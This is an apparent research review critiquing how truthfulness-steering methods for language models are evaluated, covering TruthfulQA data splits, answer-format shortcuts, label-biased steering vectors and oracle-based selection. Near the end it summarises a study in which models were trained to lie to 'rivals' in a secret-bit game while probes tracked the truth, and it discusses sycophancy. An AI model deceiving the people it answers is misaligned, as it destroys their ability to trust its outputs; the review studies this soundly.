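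*REAL* (2025) ran a partial version of the same test, reusing attention heads selected on TruthfulQA for two other question-answering datasets, MQuAKE and CLUTRR. Accuracy rose on both without further tuning. This supports the choice of heads, but ITI also learns other things from labels.

### How later work splits the benchmark

Later researchers have divided TruthfulQA in very different ways. *DISCO* (2025) uses three separate sets. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) choose settings by nested cross-validation. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) use a small fraction of the benchmark. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a demonstration notebook for a steering toolkit, scores the method mostly on questions used to fit it.

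| | Questions for fitting | Questions for choosing settings | Questions for the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Each half in turn | 81 | All 817 |
| *DISCO* | 376 | 171 | 243 |
| Wang and colleagues | Half | Four fifths of the other half | The remaining fifth, in rotation |
| Pham and colleagues | Part of a set of 81 | Apparently the same as for the final score | The rest of the 81 |
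| IBM | 797 | None (settings taken from Li and colleagues) | All 817 |

IBM's notebook sets aside 20 questions and prints the model's answers to them, but it computes multiple-choice scores on the whole benchmark, so about 98% of the scored questions had contributed to the steering vector. The MC1 score rose from 27.5% to 34.0%, roughly twice the gain that Li and colleagues measured on held-out questions. The overlap may not explain the difference, because the notebook also adjusts the scores for answer length. The overlap is harmless in a software demonstration, but it makes the 6.5-point gain unsuitable as evidence that ITI works.

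Pham and colleagues instead had too few questions. Like Li and colleagues, they took 10% of the benchmark. Li and colleagues used that 10% for tuning and then tested on the whole benchmark, whereas Pham and colleagues split their 81 questions between fitting and evaluation. They tried 11 steering strengths and reported the best. Their truthfulness scores without steering, 70.0% and 45.0%, are consistent with a test of 40 questions worth 2.5 points each. The combined score rose by about 4 points on each of two models. If the results at different strengths had a correlation of 0.8, choosing the best of 11 on 40 questions would produce a gain of about 5 points by luck alone. The error bars of about one point don't rule this out, because they measure variation between reruns on the same questions.

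To measure the effect of tuning on the evaluation questions, Wang and colleagues compared their nested scores with scores from settings tuned on the whole evaluation set. The two agreed closely, so tuning on evaluation questions doesn't always seriously inflate scores. They had about 400 evaluation questions, ten times as many as Pham and colleagues seem to have used, and many of their settings differed only slightly from one another.

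Under this cleaner protocol, ITI had mixed results on newer, instruction-trained models. The combined score rose on four of six models but fell from 56.7% to 50.9% on Llama 2 7B and from 68.9% to 68.1% on Llama 3 8B. The biggest gains, about 18 points each, were on two Gemma 2 models, where truthfulness rose by less than 2 points and informativeness by about 17. Although the vector was fitted to separate true answers from false ones, it mainly made these two models more informative, so it would be wrong to say that steering had corrected many false beliefs.

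Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the model is the same. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a combined score of 14.8% in *REAL*, 70.6% in Wang and colleagues' tests and 76.1% in Sun's. Differences in the prompts, the judges and how the marks are combined explain at least some of this gap. Steering more than doubles the score in *REAL*, to 32.1%, but that is still far below the other two baselines.

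### Clues in the answers

Even a careful split can't stop a method from learning a pattern that runs through the whole benchmark. The best-known patterns in TruthfulQA are in its original multiple-choice lists. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. Their working version got about two thirds right, compared with 22% for guessing. Because only one option is correct, one of their rules discarded options that mean the same thing. For example, if one option says "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the answer.

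These tricks require seeing the options together, but the original scoring method and ITI's probes process one answer at a time. The shortcuts that matter most for steering are therefore features of single answers, such as the negations that Namjoo and colleagues found in the revised two-option version.

When they removed the number of negations from the inputs to their six-feature classifier, its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 62.5%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) examines how well models can choose answers without the question, and Namjoo and colleagues cite an accuracy of 83% on the revised TruthfulQA for a small language model trained to do this. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a language model may recognise false claims using facts it learned in training, whereas a count of negations contains no such information.

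Namjoo and colleagues also tested what classifiers learn from the benchmark's labels. They prepared 131 questions with the usual clues reversed, so that the false answer was longer or had more negation or hedging. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA chose correctly only 26.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on a cleaned set of 476 questions raised this to 45.0%. Accuracy improved significantly for five of the nine kinds of classifier they tried, but did not clearly change on ordinary factual questions.

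This is strong evidence that training on TruthfulQA can teach a classifier something other than truthfulness. The evidence about steering is less direct, because these were trained classifiers and ITI uses a difference of averages. A direct test would be to fit ITI separately on the full benchmark and the cleaned set, then compare the two versions on the reversed questions.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* proposes dropping the multiple-choice options. Instead, the model writes its own answer, and a second model checks it against the reference. This removes the clues in the options from the test, but a steering vector fitted on the old reference answers would still carry whatever patterns they contain.

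### Near-duplicate questions

TruthfulQA also contains near-duplicate questions. "Where does it never ever stop raining?" and "Where does it rain literally all the time?" have identical gold answers. So do two questions comparing winter in New York with winter in London and in Paris. A random split into halves separates any given pair about half the time, and a split into five folds separates it 80% of the time. The method can then be trained on one question and tested on the other.

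It is unclear how much near-duplicate questions inflate steering results. In the examples that Li and colleagues list, ITI did not correct the model's answer to either question about rain, so having a near-duplicate in the benchmark did not guarantee success.

The closest measurement concerns probes on fine-tuned models. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned pairs of models on correct or incorrect answers, then trained probes to tell their activations apart. Keeping each question within a single fold lowered the AUC by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.019 at worst. This suggests that shared questions inflate the results little, but it may not apply to steering, because fine-tuning itself changed the activations enough to make the probes' task easy. When Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions,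 the AUC fell almost to chance. A direction that depends this much on wording might well score higher on test questions that nearly duplicate training questions. Grouping similar questions before splitting, or holding out whole categories, would guard against this with little extra work.

### Sun's controlled study

The broadest check on these methods is Sun's 2026 study, which tested 15 methods on five models, four of them instruction-tuned, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The methods included ITI, DoLa (which contrasts a model's layers), contrastive decoding, three learned add-ons and several ways of prompting a model to think before answering. Sun used TruthfulQA and 500 questions each from TriviaQA and HaluEval QA, a benchmark of true and hallucinated answers.

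There were six controls:

- training the add-ons on a different benchmark
- using more than one judge
- comparing with simple changes to decoding
- checking whether answer length or refusals explained a gain
- computing confidence intervals
- repeating the evaluation with three random seeds

One simple change was to lower the *temperature*, the number that divides the logits before softmax. Unlike greedy decoding, a temperature of 0.3 allows a little randomness. *Chain-of-thought* prompting has the model reason in writing before it answers, and self-critique has it review and revise its first answer. The table gives combined scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA where Sun reports them.

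| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | All 817 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 59.0 | 61.0 | 61.1 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 61.0 | | 62.1 |
| DoLa, best of seven versions | 58.0 | | |
| Contrastive decoding | 57.0 | | |
| ITI, best of three strengths | 56.0 | | |
| TRACE-LD (learned add-on) | 60.0 | | 59.1 |
| Self-critique | 71.0 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | | 73.0 | |

None of the methods that adjust activations or logits beat setting the temperature to 0.3, which requires no labels or training. The temperature change gains 1.0 point on the full benchmark, which is well within noise (p = 0.49), but it is a useful reference point. If a trained method gains a point or two and so does a trivial change to the decoding settings, the training has probably achieved nothing.

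Chain-of-thought looks far better, gaining 12 points. A version limited to one or two sentences scored 75.0% with answers less than half as long as the greedy answers, so length doesn't explain the improvement. But the gain could shrink on the full benchmark. Self-critique gained 12.5 points on 200 questions and only 3.1 on all 817, and Sun gives no full-benchmark result for chain-of-thought on this model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chain-of-thought lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.6 points, though it added 29.5 points on HaluEval QA and 16.0 on TriviaQA.

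The choice of judge made more difference than most of the methods did. Sun had two language models grade the model's answers with and without TRACE-LD, the add-on that produced the study's main result.

| Judge | Unmodified | TRACE-LD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default prompt | 59.0 | 60.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with a marking rubric | 83.0 | 80.0 | −3.0 |
| Qwen-235B | 70.0 | 49.0 | −21.0 |

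Sun writes that the wording of the judge's prompt shifts scores by 7 points, but the two Llama results for the unmodified model differ by 24 points, so a gain of a few points from a single judge is very weak evidence of improvement. Determining which judge is right would take human marking.

### How far the study's own claims hold up

Sun attributes most of the fall in TRACE-LD's effect, from +7.5 points under ordinary conditions to −2.0 under strict ones, to contamination. But the +7.5 came from training with a 27% overlap, and the same overlap cost 1.5 points in the second experiment, which also tried smaller ones:

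| Training data | Share of TruthfulQA in training | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA, 512 examples | 0% | +1.5 |
| Similar questions, 100 examples | 0% | +1.0 |
| TruthfulQA, 40 examples | 5% | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, 220 examples | 27% | −1.5 |

Sun interprets the downward trend as a contamination effect, but memorising answers should raise the score on the memorised questions. The trend may also be noise. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions, so the top and bottom rows would differ by only six answers.

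Scoring the overlapping questions separately would show how much contamination mattered. If memorisation produced the whole 7.5-point gain, accuracy on the 27% of questions that appeared in training must have risen by about 28 points, with no change on the rest.

Sun puts the smallest effect that the study could reliably detect at 4.8 points, meaning that it would detect a true effect of that size 80% of the time. The main results give this figure alongside the full benchmark, but the limitations section attaches it to 200 questions. The number of answers that changed provides a check. If a method corrects $W$ answers and spoils $L$ out of $n$, then

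$$\text{smallest detectable effect} \approx 2.8 \times \frac{\sqrt{W+L}}{n}$$

TRACE-LD corrected 72 of 817 answers and spoiled 88, which puts the smallest reliably detectable gain at 4.3 points. With 200 questions and the same rate of change, it would be about 9 points. An estimate of 4.8 points is therefore reasonable for the full benchmark but much too optimistic for the smaller tests. The study could easily have missed a true gain of 2 or 3 points, so it can't show that these methods have no effect.

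The training data, HaluEval QA, doesn't overlap TruthfulQA, but Namjoo and colleagues found that its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3. Their six features separate the two with an AUC of 0.973. An add-on trained on this data could learn to detect length instead of truth. TRACE-LD also lowered the Llama model's score on HaluEval QA itself by 5.8 points, so it may simply be a poor method. If so, its failure on TruthfulQA is weak evidence about better methods.

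Sun reimplemented DoLa and ITI because their official code did not support Llama 3, so the results for these older methods depend on the new code. Sun tried ITI at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, while Li and colleagues used 15 on LLaMA-7B, although the right strength may differ between models. Wang and colleagues also found no improvement from ITI on Llama 3 8B, which gives Sun's finding some independent support. A fault in the new code could still explain the DoLa result.

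Sun's seven-point checklist is useful despite these problems. Researchers should report how much the training and test data overlap, use judges from more than one model family, and try at least two prompts for each judge. A new method should also beat a sweep of simple decoding settings. The remaining items are to report results separately for answers of similar length and for non-refusals, include paired confidence intervals, and use at least three random seeds.

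The checklist has no item on how researchers chose the layer or steering strength. Sun reported the best of seven DoLa versions and the best of three ITI strengths, which gives both methods an unfair advantage if Sun chose them using the same questions as the reported scores. Both methods still scored below greedy decoding, so the advantage doesn't undermine Sun's conclusion, but it would matter a great deal in a paper that reported a gain.

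## Steering vectors that push towards one label

Suppose a model answers "yes" to almost every yes-or-no question, so it gets nearly all the questions whose correct answer is "no" wrong. Someone might try to fix this by computing the model's average internal state on the few "no" questions it gets right, subtracting its average state on the ones it gets wrong, and adding the resulting steering vector. But the model gets these questions right by answering "no" and wrong by answering "yes", so the vector also captures the difference between the two output labels. Adding it may do little more than make "no" more likely. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, call this the *label-outcome confound*.

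Holding out test questions doesn't solve the problem. If the correct answer to every test question is "no", a vector that favours "no" will do well on new questions too.

### From a mean difference to a constant bonus

We can derive the push from the algebra of the last layer. Let $w_{\text{no}}$ and $w_{\text{yes}}$ be the columns of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ for the two labels. The model's *margin* for "no" is the difference between their logits:

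$$m = z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}} = h\,(w_{\text{no}} - w_{\text{yes}})$$

If these are the only plausible answers, greedy decoding picks "no" whenever $m$ is positive. Steering after the last layer shifts the logits by the same $\alpha vW_U$ on every question, so "no" gets a constant bonus $b$:

$$m' = m + b, \qquad b = \alpha v\,(w_{\text{no}} - w_{\text{yes}})$$

If $v$ is the average state on successes minus the average state on failures, then

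$$b = \alpha\,(\bar{m}_{\text{successes}} - \bar{m}_{\text{failures}})$$

In this example, every success has a positive margin and every failure has a negative one, so $b$ must be positive. The vector therefore favours "no", whatever else it contains. A bonus of 3 multiplies the odds of "no" against "yes" by about 20.

If the correct answer to every question on a test is "no", a model with a large enough bonus $b$ added to "no" scores 100%, as would a program that always prints "no". When the correct answer is "yes", the same bonus makes the model wrong on every question it had answered correctly by a margin smaller than $b$.

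The confound shrinks as errors spread across both classes. If the model answered "no" on a share $p_s$ of the successes and $p_f$ of the failures, the label's contribution to $v$ is roughly proportional to $p_s - p_f$. That difference is 1 in the example above. If the pools include both kinds of question in equal numbers and the model errs equally often on each, both shares are one half and the label's contribution cancels out.

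A mean difference picks up anything else that differs consistently between the two pools. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when they came from the same prompt wording and different questions, but 0.37 when the wording changed. Researchers can also use the effect on purpose. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) groups a model's states by the letter the model is about to choose, then uses the difference between the group averages to push the model towards a particular letter.

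Steering at an earlier layer does not necessarily give a constant bonus. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) trained steering vectors for maths problems at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To", and appending "To" to the prompt recovered about three quarters of the gain. Vectors at earlier layers shifted the output in a very different direction. Projecting an earlier vector through $W_U$ can still be informative. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a measure based on this projection correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked for different concepts.

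The maths result also shows that a constant bonus can be useful. The problems have different answers, so a preference for "To" cannot supply them, and the bonus must have helped the model start its solutions better. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) similarly reports small but consistent accuracy gains from fixed logit bonuses that favour the layout of correct solutions. A constant bonus amounts to answer injection when it favours an answer that is correct throughout the test.

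### An apparent repair to 100%

Yuan and Vlachos studied a logical task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, then labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise or "contradiction" if the premise rules it out. They generated the questions from templates and Wikidata relations. Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered "entailment" almost every time.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Accuracy without steering |
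|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob. | Bob is a friend of Alice. | Entailment | 99.7% |
| Alice is taller than Bob. Bob is taller than Charlie. | Alice is taller than Charlie. | Entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob. | Alice is married to Alice. | Contradiction | 0% |
| Alice is next to Bob. Bob is next to Charlie. | Alice is next to Charlie. | Contradiction | 0% |

Because 70% of the 16,384 questions were entailments, the model scored 69.6% overall without detecting a single contradiction.

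The team subtracted the model's average state on failures from its average state on successes, scaled the result to length 1 and added it at layer 13 of 16 with a strength of 1.5. Accuracy on the contradiction rules rose to 100%, and nothing changed on the entailment rules. They report the same recovery to 100% for models from the Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families.

The vector did no damage on the entailment rules because Yuan and Vlachos switched it on only for the two rule types whose answer is "contradiction". This gate looks up only the rule type, but each type in this benchmark has a single correct label, so the type reveals the answer. A program that printed "contradiction" when the gate was on and "entailment" when it was off would get every question right without a language model. Yuan and Vlachos call this setup *oracle gating* and use it as a best case for their audit, not as something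 a user could deploy.

Their audit, *Cross-Rule Transfer*, removes the gate:

1. Find related rules on which the unsteered model is at least 95% accurate.
2. Apply the vector to every question from those rules.
3. Count the answers that change from right to wrong, and check which label replaces them.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, classify the intervention as a general repair. If it falls and most errors carry the target label, classify it as a label override.

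Steering reduced accuracy on 500 entailment questions from 99.6% to 40.4%. The steered model answered 202 correctly and answered "contradiction" to the other 298. Five random samples gave similar results, within about a percentage point.

The competent rules need to use the same labels as the failing ones. Testing on unrelated trivia wouldn't reveal the problem because "contradiction" is never a candidate answer there. The competent rules also need to have the opposite correct answer, which the protocol doesn't state, because a vector that favours "contradiction" would easily pass on other rules whose answer is "contradiction". Even a control with the right labels can be too different from the task. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that steering rarely made models answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", but did so much more often on absurd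 questions closer to the task.

### Does the vector only change the label?

In their most convincing further test, Yuan and Vlachos varied where they applied the vector. The model wrote its reasoning before its label. Steering only the label token recovered all the contradictions, while steering only the reasoning recovered none, so the vector probably does not work by repairing the written reasoning. The model might make its real judgement at the label token, and the vector might alter that judgement, but the 298 false contradictions make it unlikely that the vector improves it.

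They also compared steering with a *direct logit bias*, which adds 3 to the logit of the target label and leaves the activations alone. With the gate on, it too scored 100%. On three other reasoning benchmarks, its accuracy matched that of steering exactly:

| | No steering | Steering | Direct logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SpartQA (spatial relations) | 71% | 29% | 29% |
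| ProntoQA (chains of deduction) | 54% | 46% | 46% |

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the team had tuned the logit bias to produce the same shift as steering. On all three benchmarks, the steered model also went from answering "entailment" every time to answering "contradiction" every time, which is why each pair of scores adds up to 100%. Any sufficiently strong push towards "contradiction" would have produced the same figures. The table does show that accuracy can stay the same even when every answer is reversed, as happened on CLUTRR.

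The collapse also occurred with another way of building the vector and on another dataset. A vector built with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the states vary most, reduced accuracy on the entailment rules to 44.2%. On questions from MNLI, a dataset of natural sentences, a vector fitted to the model's failures reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4%.

### Problems with the evidence

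The largest problem is the test of steering strength. Yuan and Vlachos write that strengths up to 0.5 are too weak to recover contradictions, that strengths of 1.0 or more override the model's answers, and that nothing in between works. Their table, which they label as ungated, contradicts this:

| Strength | Accuracy on the main task | Accuracy on CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 50% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
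| 1.5 and 2.0 | 68.3% | 50% |

Read literally, the table shows that a strength of 0.25 fixes both tasks completely without a gate. A constant bonus could do that only if the model's margins already separated the two classes perfectly. However, an appendix describes the perfect scores as recovery on "contradiction items", so the middle row may leave out the entailment questions that the other rows include. The fall to 40.4% applies to a strength of 1.5. We can't tell from the sweep whether a weaker push would correct contradictions without spoiling entailments, but rerunning it with separate scores for each label would show this.

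The paper also gives two incompatible accounts of how the vector was built. According to an appendix, both pools contained 100 contradiction questions, and the successes came from prompts with worked examples. That setup has the label-outcome confound, and the worked examples may add a second. But in the discussion of a shuffled-label control, the successes are almost all entailment questions and the failures almost all contradictions. The model would then have answered "entailment" in both pools, so the difference between the pools could not be a difference between output labels. The appendix's account fits the results better, because the vector did push towards "contradiction".

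The explanation in terms of $\alpha vW_U$ also needs testing, because three layers still process the state after layer 13. The most direct test is to measure the cosine between the vector and the label direction in $W_U$. Yuan and Vlachos leave this to future work, although it takes little compute on an open model and they recommend it in their own checklist.

A constant label cannot explain the DeepSeek results. Without steering, the model's answers were mostly unreadable. With steering, it scored 100% on CLUTRR, which Yuan and Vlachos attribute to a forced label that happened to match the correct answers. But they describe the test as evenly split between the two labels, so forcing one label would have scored 50%. They also describe the steered model's answers as mixed. Perhaps steering fixed the format and made the model's own answers readable, or perhaps there is a scoring error.

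Some of the gold labels are questionable too. If Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, Alice may well be next to Charlie, for example at a small round table. The premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis, and the task has no third label for such cases. The model was still wrong to answer "entailment", but a vector that makes it answer "contradiction" has not improved its logic.

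The main finding still holds. At the strength the team selected, the vector that seemed to repair the model removed most of its accuracy on closely related questions. It remains an open question whether every such vector only favors one label.

### Yes-or-no questions about facts

The study concerns logical inference rather than factual recall. TruthfulQA also differs from it in having sentences as answers, so a vector can't push the model towards one of two labels. The nearest equivalent is pushing the model to open with a negation, which is more common in the benchmark's true answers than in its false ones. Nobody has yet run Cross-Rule Transfer on ITI, but other experiments have steered models on yes-or-no questions about facts.

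Some of these experiments change the answer on purpose. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) adds a "truth direction" to false statements to turn the model's "No" into "Yes". *MURANO* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment by Marks and Tegmark. Adding the direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's usual scores on false and true statements, and subtracting it from true statements closed 98%. *MURANO*'s vector came from the statements alone, before the model gave any answer, so the label-outcome confound isn't built in. The direction clearly influences the answer, but the test can't rule out a label push, because a vector that only made the model prefer the word "TRUE" would also influence it.

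*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether a vector meant to stop a model from flattering its users also made it reject facts. The vector was the difference between states in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct disagreed with a user and states in which it agreed. On matters of taste, such as cats against dogs, the unsteered model agreed about 93% of the time with whichever side the user took. Steering cut that agreement by 89%. It also reduced agreement with facts, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real, by 14% or 20%, depending on the analysis.

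A test using only false claims would have missed this. The model already agreed with fewer than 6% of them, so a push towards disagreement could have changed few of its answers.

The unequal drops in agreement don't rule out a uniform push towards "no". Buchan argues that they are too unequal for one, since both kinds of agreement started at similar rates, but the model's margins can differ widely even when the rates are similar. A model that agrees in 20 out of 20 trials may favour "yes" by 5 logits or by 15, and adding 8 logits to "no" would reverse its answer only in the first case.

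Swapping what the labels mean better separates a preference for a word from a judgement. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, then steered along the difference between their average states on correct and incorrect answers. The table shows how much one unit of steering raised the logit of the response meaning "correct" relative to that of the other response.

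| Response meaning "correct" | Response meaning "incorrect" | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2.39 |
| A | B | 1.30 |
| B | A | 0.46 |

If steering had only favoured the letter A, the last figure would have been negative. If the effects of meaning and letter add, the effect of meaning is the average of the two letter results, 0.88 logits, and the effect of the letter A is half their difference, 0.42 logits. Steering therefore did more than favour a token, though part of its effect depended on the response format. It may still have favoured the verdict "correct" for both right and wrong answers. Swapping the labels can't detect that, so it is also necessary to compare questions with different true answers.

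### Accuracy by answer class

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, made this comparison while studying a related confound in probes. The experiments use a simple game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1. It should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on ally conversations can't distinguish the true bit from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always the same. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's two AUCs must add up to one:

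$$\text{AUC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to lie to rivals, such a probe had an AUC for the truth of 0.006 at the last layer, meaning it ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly by the prescribed lie. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same states. This second probe had twice as many training examples, but its success shows that the states still contained information about the truth.

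The steering experiments show why overall accuracy is not enough. In one set, Qwen2.5-14B had to work out the bit from a comparison of two quantities, with an instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu steered it along the direction of the ally-trained probe and counted truthful answers to rivals. Moving from a strong negative push to an equally strong positive one had opposite effects on the two classes:

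| True answer | Truthful, negative push | Truthful, positive push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 68.9% |
| 0 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

The model gave 84 more truthful answers when the bit was 1 and 35 fewer when it was 0. Over about 1,000 conversations, this is a net gain of 5 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for a modest improvement in honesty. On a test containing only 1s, the gain would be 16 points. In another experiment, a strong enough push made every answer truthful when the bit was 1 and none truthful when it was 0. Reversing the push had the opposite effect, and overall truthfulness was about 50% in both cases.

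Two of the trained models showed the same pattern without any steering. Each gave rivals the same answer in every conversation, so it seemed to lie to them about half the time.

The split shows that the push didn't make the model more truthful for both labels, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. As Jayabahu notes, strengthening a genuine internal representation of "the bit is 1" would also help when the bit is 1 and hurt when it is 0.

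For a benchmark on which a share $\pi$ of the questions have the favoured answer, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \pi\,\Delta_{\text{favoured}} + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_{\text{other}}$$

In the study by Yuan and Vlachos, steering raised accuracy by 100 points on contradictions and lowered it by 59 on entailments. With those figures, ungated steering would raise overall accuracy on any test with more than about 37% contradictions and lower it on any test with fewer. On a balanced test, accuracy would rise from about 50% to 70%.

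That rise would be real, and a constant bonus can produce it. With the bonus, the model still answered "entailment" for 40% of the entailments but for none of the contradictions, so it must already have favoured "entailment" more strongly on some true entailments than on any contradiction. Without the bonus, its threshold for answering "contradiction" was too high to use that difference.

Signal-detection theory separates these two things. Let $H$ be the rate at which a model gives an answer when it is right, $F$ the rate at which it gives the same answer when it is wrong, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Sensitivity* $d'$ measures how well the model tells the two cases apart, and the *criterion* $c$ measures how reluctant it is to give the answer:

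$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Suppose a model detects 16% of contradictions and raises a false alarm on 2% of entailments. Its sensitivity is 1 and its criterion is 1.5. A constant bonus that brings the criterion to zero would raise the detection rate to 69% and the false alarm rate to 31%. Accuracy on a balanced test would rise from 57% to 69%, but sensitivity would stay at 1.

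*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models deciding whether to act, for example by calling a software tool. Steering five models towards acting on five benchmarks lowered accuracy, averaged over the two classes, in 12 of the 25 pairs of model and benchmark. Only one pair got worse when the direction and strength of the push were chosen using 50 labelled examples from each benchmark. But on the benchmarks with a fixed answer token, adding a constant to that token's logit did as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases, with the constant chosen using the same examples. Anyone who reports that a vector improves yes-or-no answers should therefore also test the effect of adding a constant to the logit.

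Removing the label from the vector is harder than detecting it. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the answers in the two pools or projecting out the label direction, but report no results for either. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that biases towards particular answer tokens and positions often made steering unreliable, and that simple changes to the data did not fix these biases. In Jayabahu's game, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation detected the truth more accurately, but steering with it usually affected behaviour less. In one model, when the bit was 1, steering along the ally-trained direction varied the share of truthful answers from 16% to 93%, compared with only 37% to 52% for the direction trained on both kinds.

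Splitting accuracy by answer class can still miss the effect of a vector that pushes towards different labels on different questions. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a fixed vector to favour correct answers on tests of social bias and safety. The vector instead reinforced whichever answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. This can happen even if neither label gains overall.

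## Methods that consult the correct answer for each question

Suppose a researcher has two steering vectors, one strong enough to make a model answer "yes" to any question and one strong enough to make it answer "no". For each question, the researcher looks up the gold answer and applies the matching vector. The model then scores 100% on any set of yes-or-no questions, even if its unsteered answers are no better than chance. The two vectors are the same for every question, so all the information about the answers comes from the choice between them, at one bit per question.

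A *per-question oracle* is a procedure that consults the gold answer to the question being answered. It can choose a vector, a layer or a steering strength, or decide when a model should stop revising its answer. Yuan and Vlachos used a gate that looked up only the type of question, but it had the same effect.

Suppose a classifier, rather than the correct answer, determines which way to push the model on each question. If the classifier is right on 85% of the questions and the pushes always work, the steered model also scores 85%, whether it started at 50% or at 80%, because steering only copies the classifier's answers into the model's output. The steered model should therefore be compared with the classifier alone rather than with the unsteered model.

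Weaker pushes leave the model some say. Let $m$ now be the model's margin for "yes", and let $g$ be $+1$ when the classifier predicts "yes" and $-1$ when it predicts "no". A push worth $b$ logits gives

$$m' = m + b\,g$$

This is a weighted vote between the model and the classifier, and it can be more accurate than either if they make different mistakes. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated and the classifier's errors are independent of the model's, the best weight for a classifier with accuracy $q$ is $b = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, or about 1.7 logits when $q$ is 85%. Adding that number to a logit doesn't require a steering vector, so the vote is a second baseline that steering has to beat to show that it contributed anything more.

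### The best of several attempts

An oracle doesn't need pushes that force an answer. It can also pick the best of several ordinary attempts. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, the attempts are independent, and the oracle picks a correct one whenever there is one, accuracy after $k$ attempts is

$$A_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A method that uses the correct answer to pick the best of five steering strengths for each yes-or-no question would appear to reach 97% accuracy even if every strength produced coin-flip answers. Picking the single strength that scores best across all 817 questions of a benchmark would gain only about 2 points by luck.

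Real attempts are usually less varied than the formula assumes. If a model always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong, extra attempts don't raise its score. Attempts that never repeat a mistake do better than the formula predicts. Someone guessing at random among four options is certain to be right by the fourth guess if they never repeat an answer, compared with a 68% chance if they may repeat. A fair baseline therefore gives the unmodified model the same number of attempts and the same oracle as the method being tested.

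Selecting among attempts is legitimate when the user can check them too, as a programmer can by running a program against tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using the results of hidden checks in a retry loop only if the deployed system has an equivalent source of feedback. Otherwise, the experiment measures "correction under privileged supervision".

### Choosing the strength or the layer

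Inference-Time Intervention uses one steering strength for every question. In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that different questions were answered correctly at different strengths. Picking the right strength for each question would require the gold answers, so they trained a classifier to predict which answers are correct. Their method, LITO, generates an answer at each of five strengths and applies the classifier to the model's last-layer states. It returns the most confident of the answers predicted to be correct, or "I have no comment" if it predicts that none are correct.

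On Natural Questions, LITO raised the score of Llama-2-Chat-7B from 29.2 to 38.8, while the best single steering strength, picked with hindsight, reached 31.7. But the score is the geometric mean of accuracy and truthfulness, and abstentions count as truthful. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly and the rest wrongly would score 30. If a classifier replaced half of the wrong answers with "I have no comment", truthfulness would rise to 65% and the score to 44, with no steering and no new correct answers. Running the same kind of classifier on the unsteered model's answers would isolate the benefit of steering.

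LITO's advantage was much smaller on TruthfulQA. It scored 49.6, 54.3 and 45.0 on three chat models, against 49.9, 54.2 and 43.1 for the best alternative on each. With about 400 test questions, these differences are too small to mean much.

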